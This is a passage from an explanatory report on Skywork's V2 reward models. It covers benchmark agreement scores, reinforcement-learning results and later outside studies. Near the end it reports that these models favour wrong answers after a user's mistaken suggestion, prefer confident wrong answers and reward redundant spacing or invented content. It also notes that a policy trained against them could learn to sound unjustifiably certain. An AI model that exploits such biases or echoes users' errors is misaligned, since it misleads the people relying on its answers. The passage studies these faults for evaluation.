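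The PPE-P scores need an independent check. Skywork's two best models match the human vote on 77.3% and 79.8% of pairs, while a model trained on the 100,000 Arena votes matched only 69.4%. A model can't be expected to match single votes more often than voters choose the more popular response, so a score of 79.8% requires about four in five voters, on average, to favour that response. That much agreement is possible, but Gemini 3 Flash matched only 68% of votes in another Arena sample, and most earlier reward models scored below 65% on PPE-P.

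The 8B Llama version agreed with Skywork's own held-out human labels 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The team also used its reward models to train two language models with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average of four benchmark scores.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Then older Skywork reward model, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
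| Then older Skywork reward model, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Then V2 reward model, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Then V2 reward model, Llama 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Official instruction-tuned version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The new 4B reward model did better than an older one almost seven times its size, so the improvement extends beyond pairwise tests. However, the prompts for reinforcement learning came from Skywork's own preference data, which probably helped the new reward models because they had trained on similar prompts. The old and new reward models also have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation. AI judges score these benchmarks, so it's unclear how much ordinary users would notice the improvement.

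### Results from other teams in 2026

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) provides an outside baseline for the curated data. It trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B Instruct on only the 80,000 seed pairs, and the model averaged 66.9% on RM-Bench. Skywork reports 86.1% for the same base model trained on the curated mixture. The two training setups differed, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a 19-point gap.

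The base model matters as well. Trained on the same data, Skywork's Llama 8B version averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, while its Qwen3 8B version averaged 79.3.

Despite their high benchmark scores, the V2 models can still be swayed by a user's wrong suggestion. *One Bias After Another* tested three of them on questions they could answer correctly, after adding such a suggestion. The Llama 8B model then favoured the wrong answer 30.8% of the time, the Qwen3 8B model 23.7%, and the Qwen3 0.6B model 43.1%. Both of Skywork's 8B models did better than another developer's Llama 8B reward model, which favoured the wrong answer 58.3% of the time.

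All five reward models in that study also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained against these reward models could learn to sound certain without good reason.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to propose and refine possible faults in a reward model. They found that the 8B V2 model often mistakenly favours responses with redundant spacing or invented content. The model evidently still takes some stylistic shortcuts, despite its strong scores on RM-Bench.

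Newer systems have caught up with the Llama 8B version in some comparisons. In *Skill-RM* (2026), however, its average of 85.6 across three benchmarks is still higher than those of the listed generative reward models with complete results. Its individual scores are identical to those Skywork reported, so the table probably repeats them and shouldn't count as a replication.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a Skywork reward model with a method that scores responses against learned written criteria. The Skywork model has a higher average on three general benchmarks, 90.3 against 87.2, and a large lead on safety. On following precise instructions, the criteria-based method scores 81.9% and the Skywork model 64.1%.
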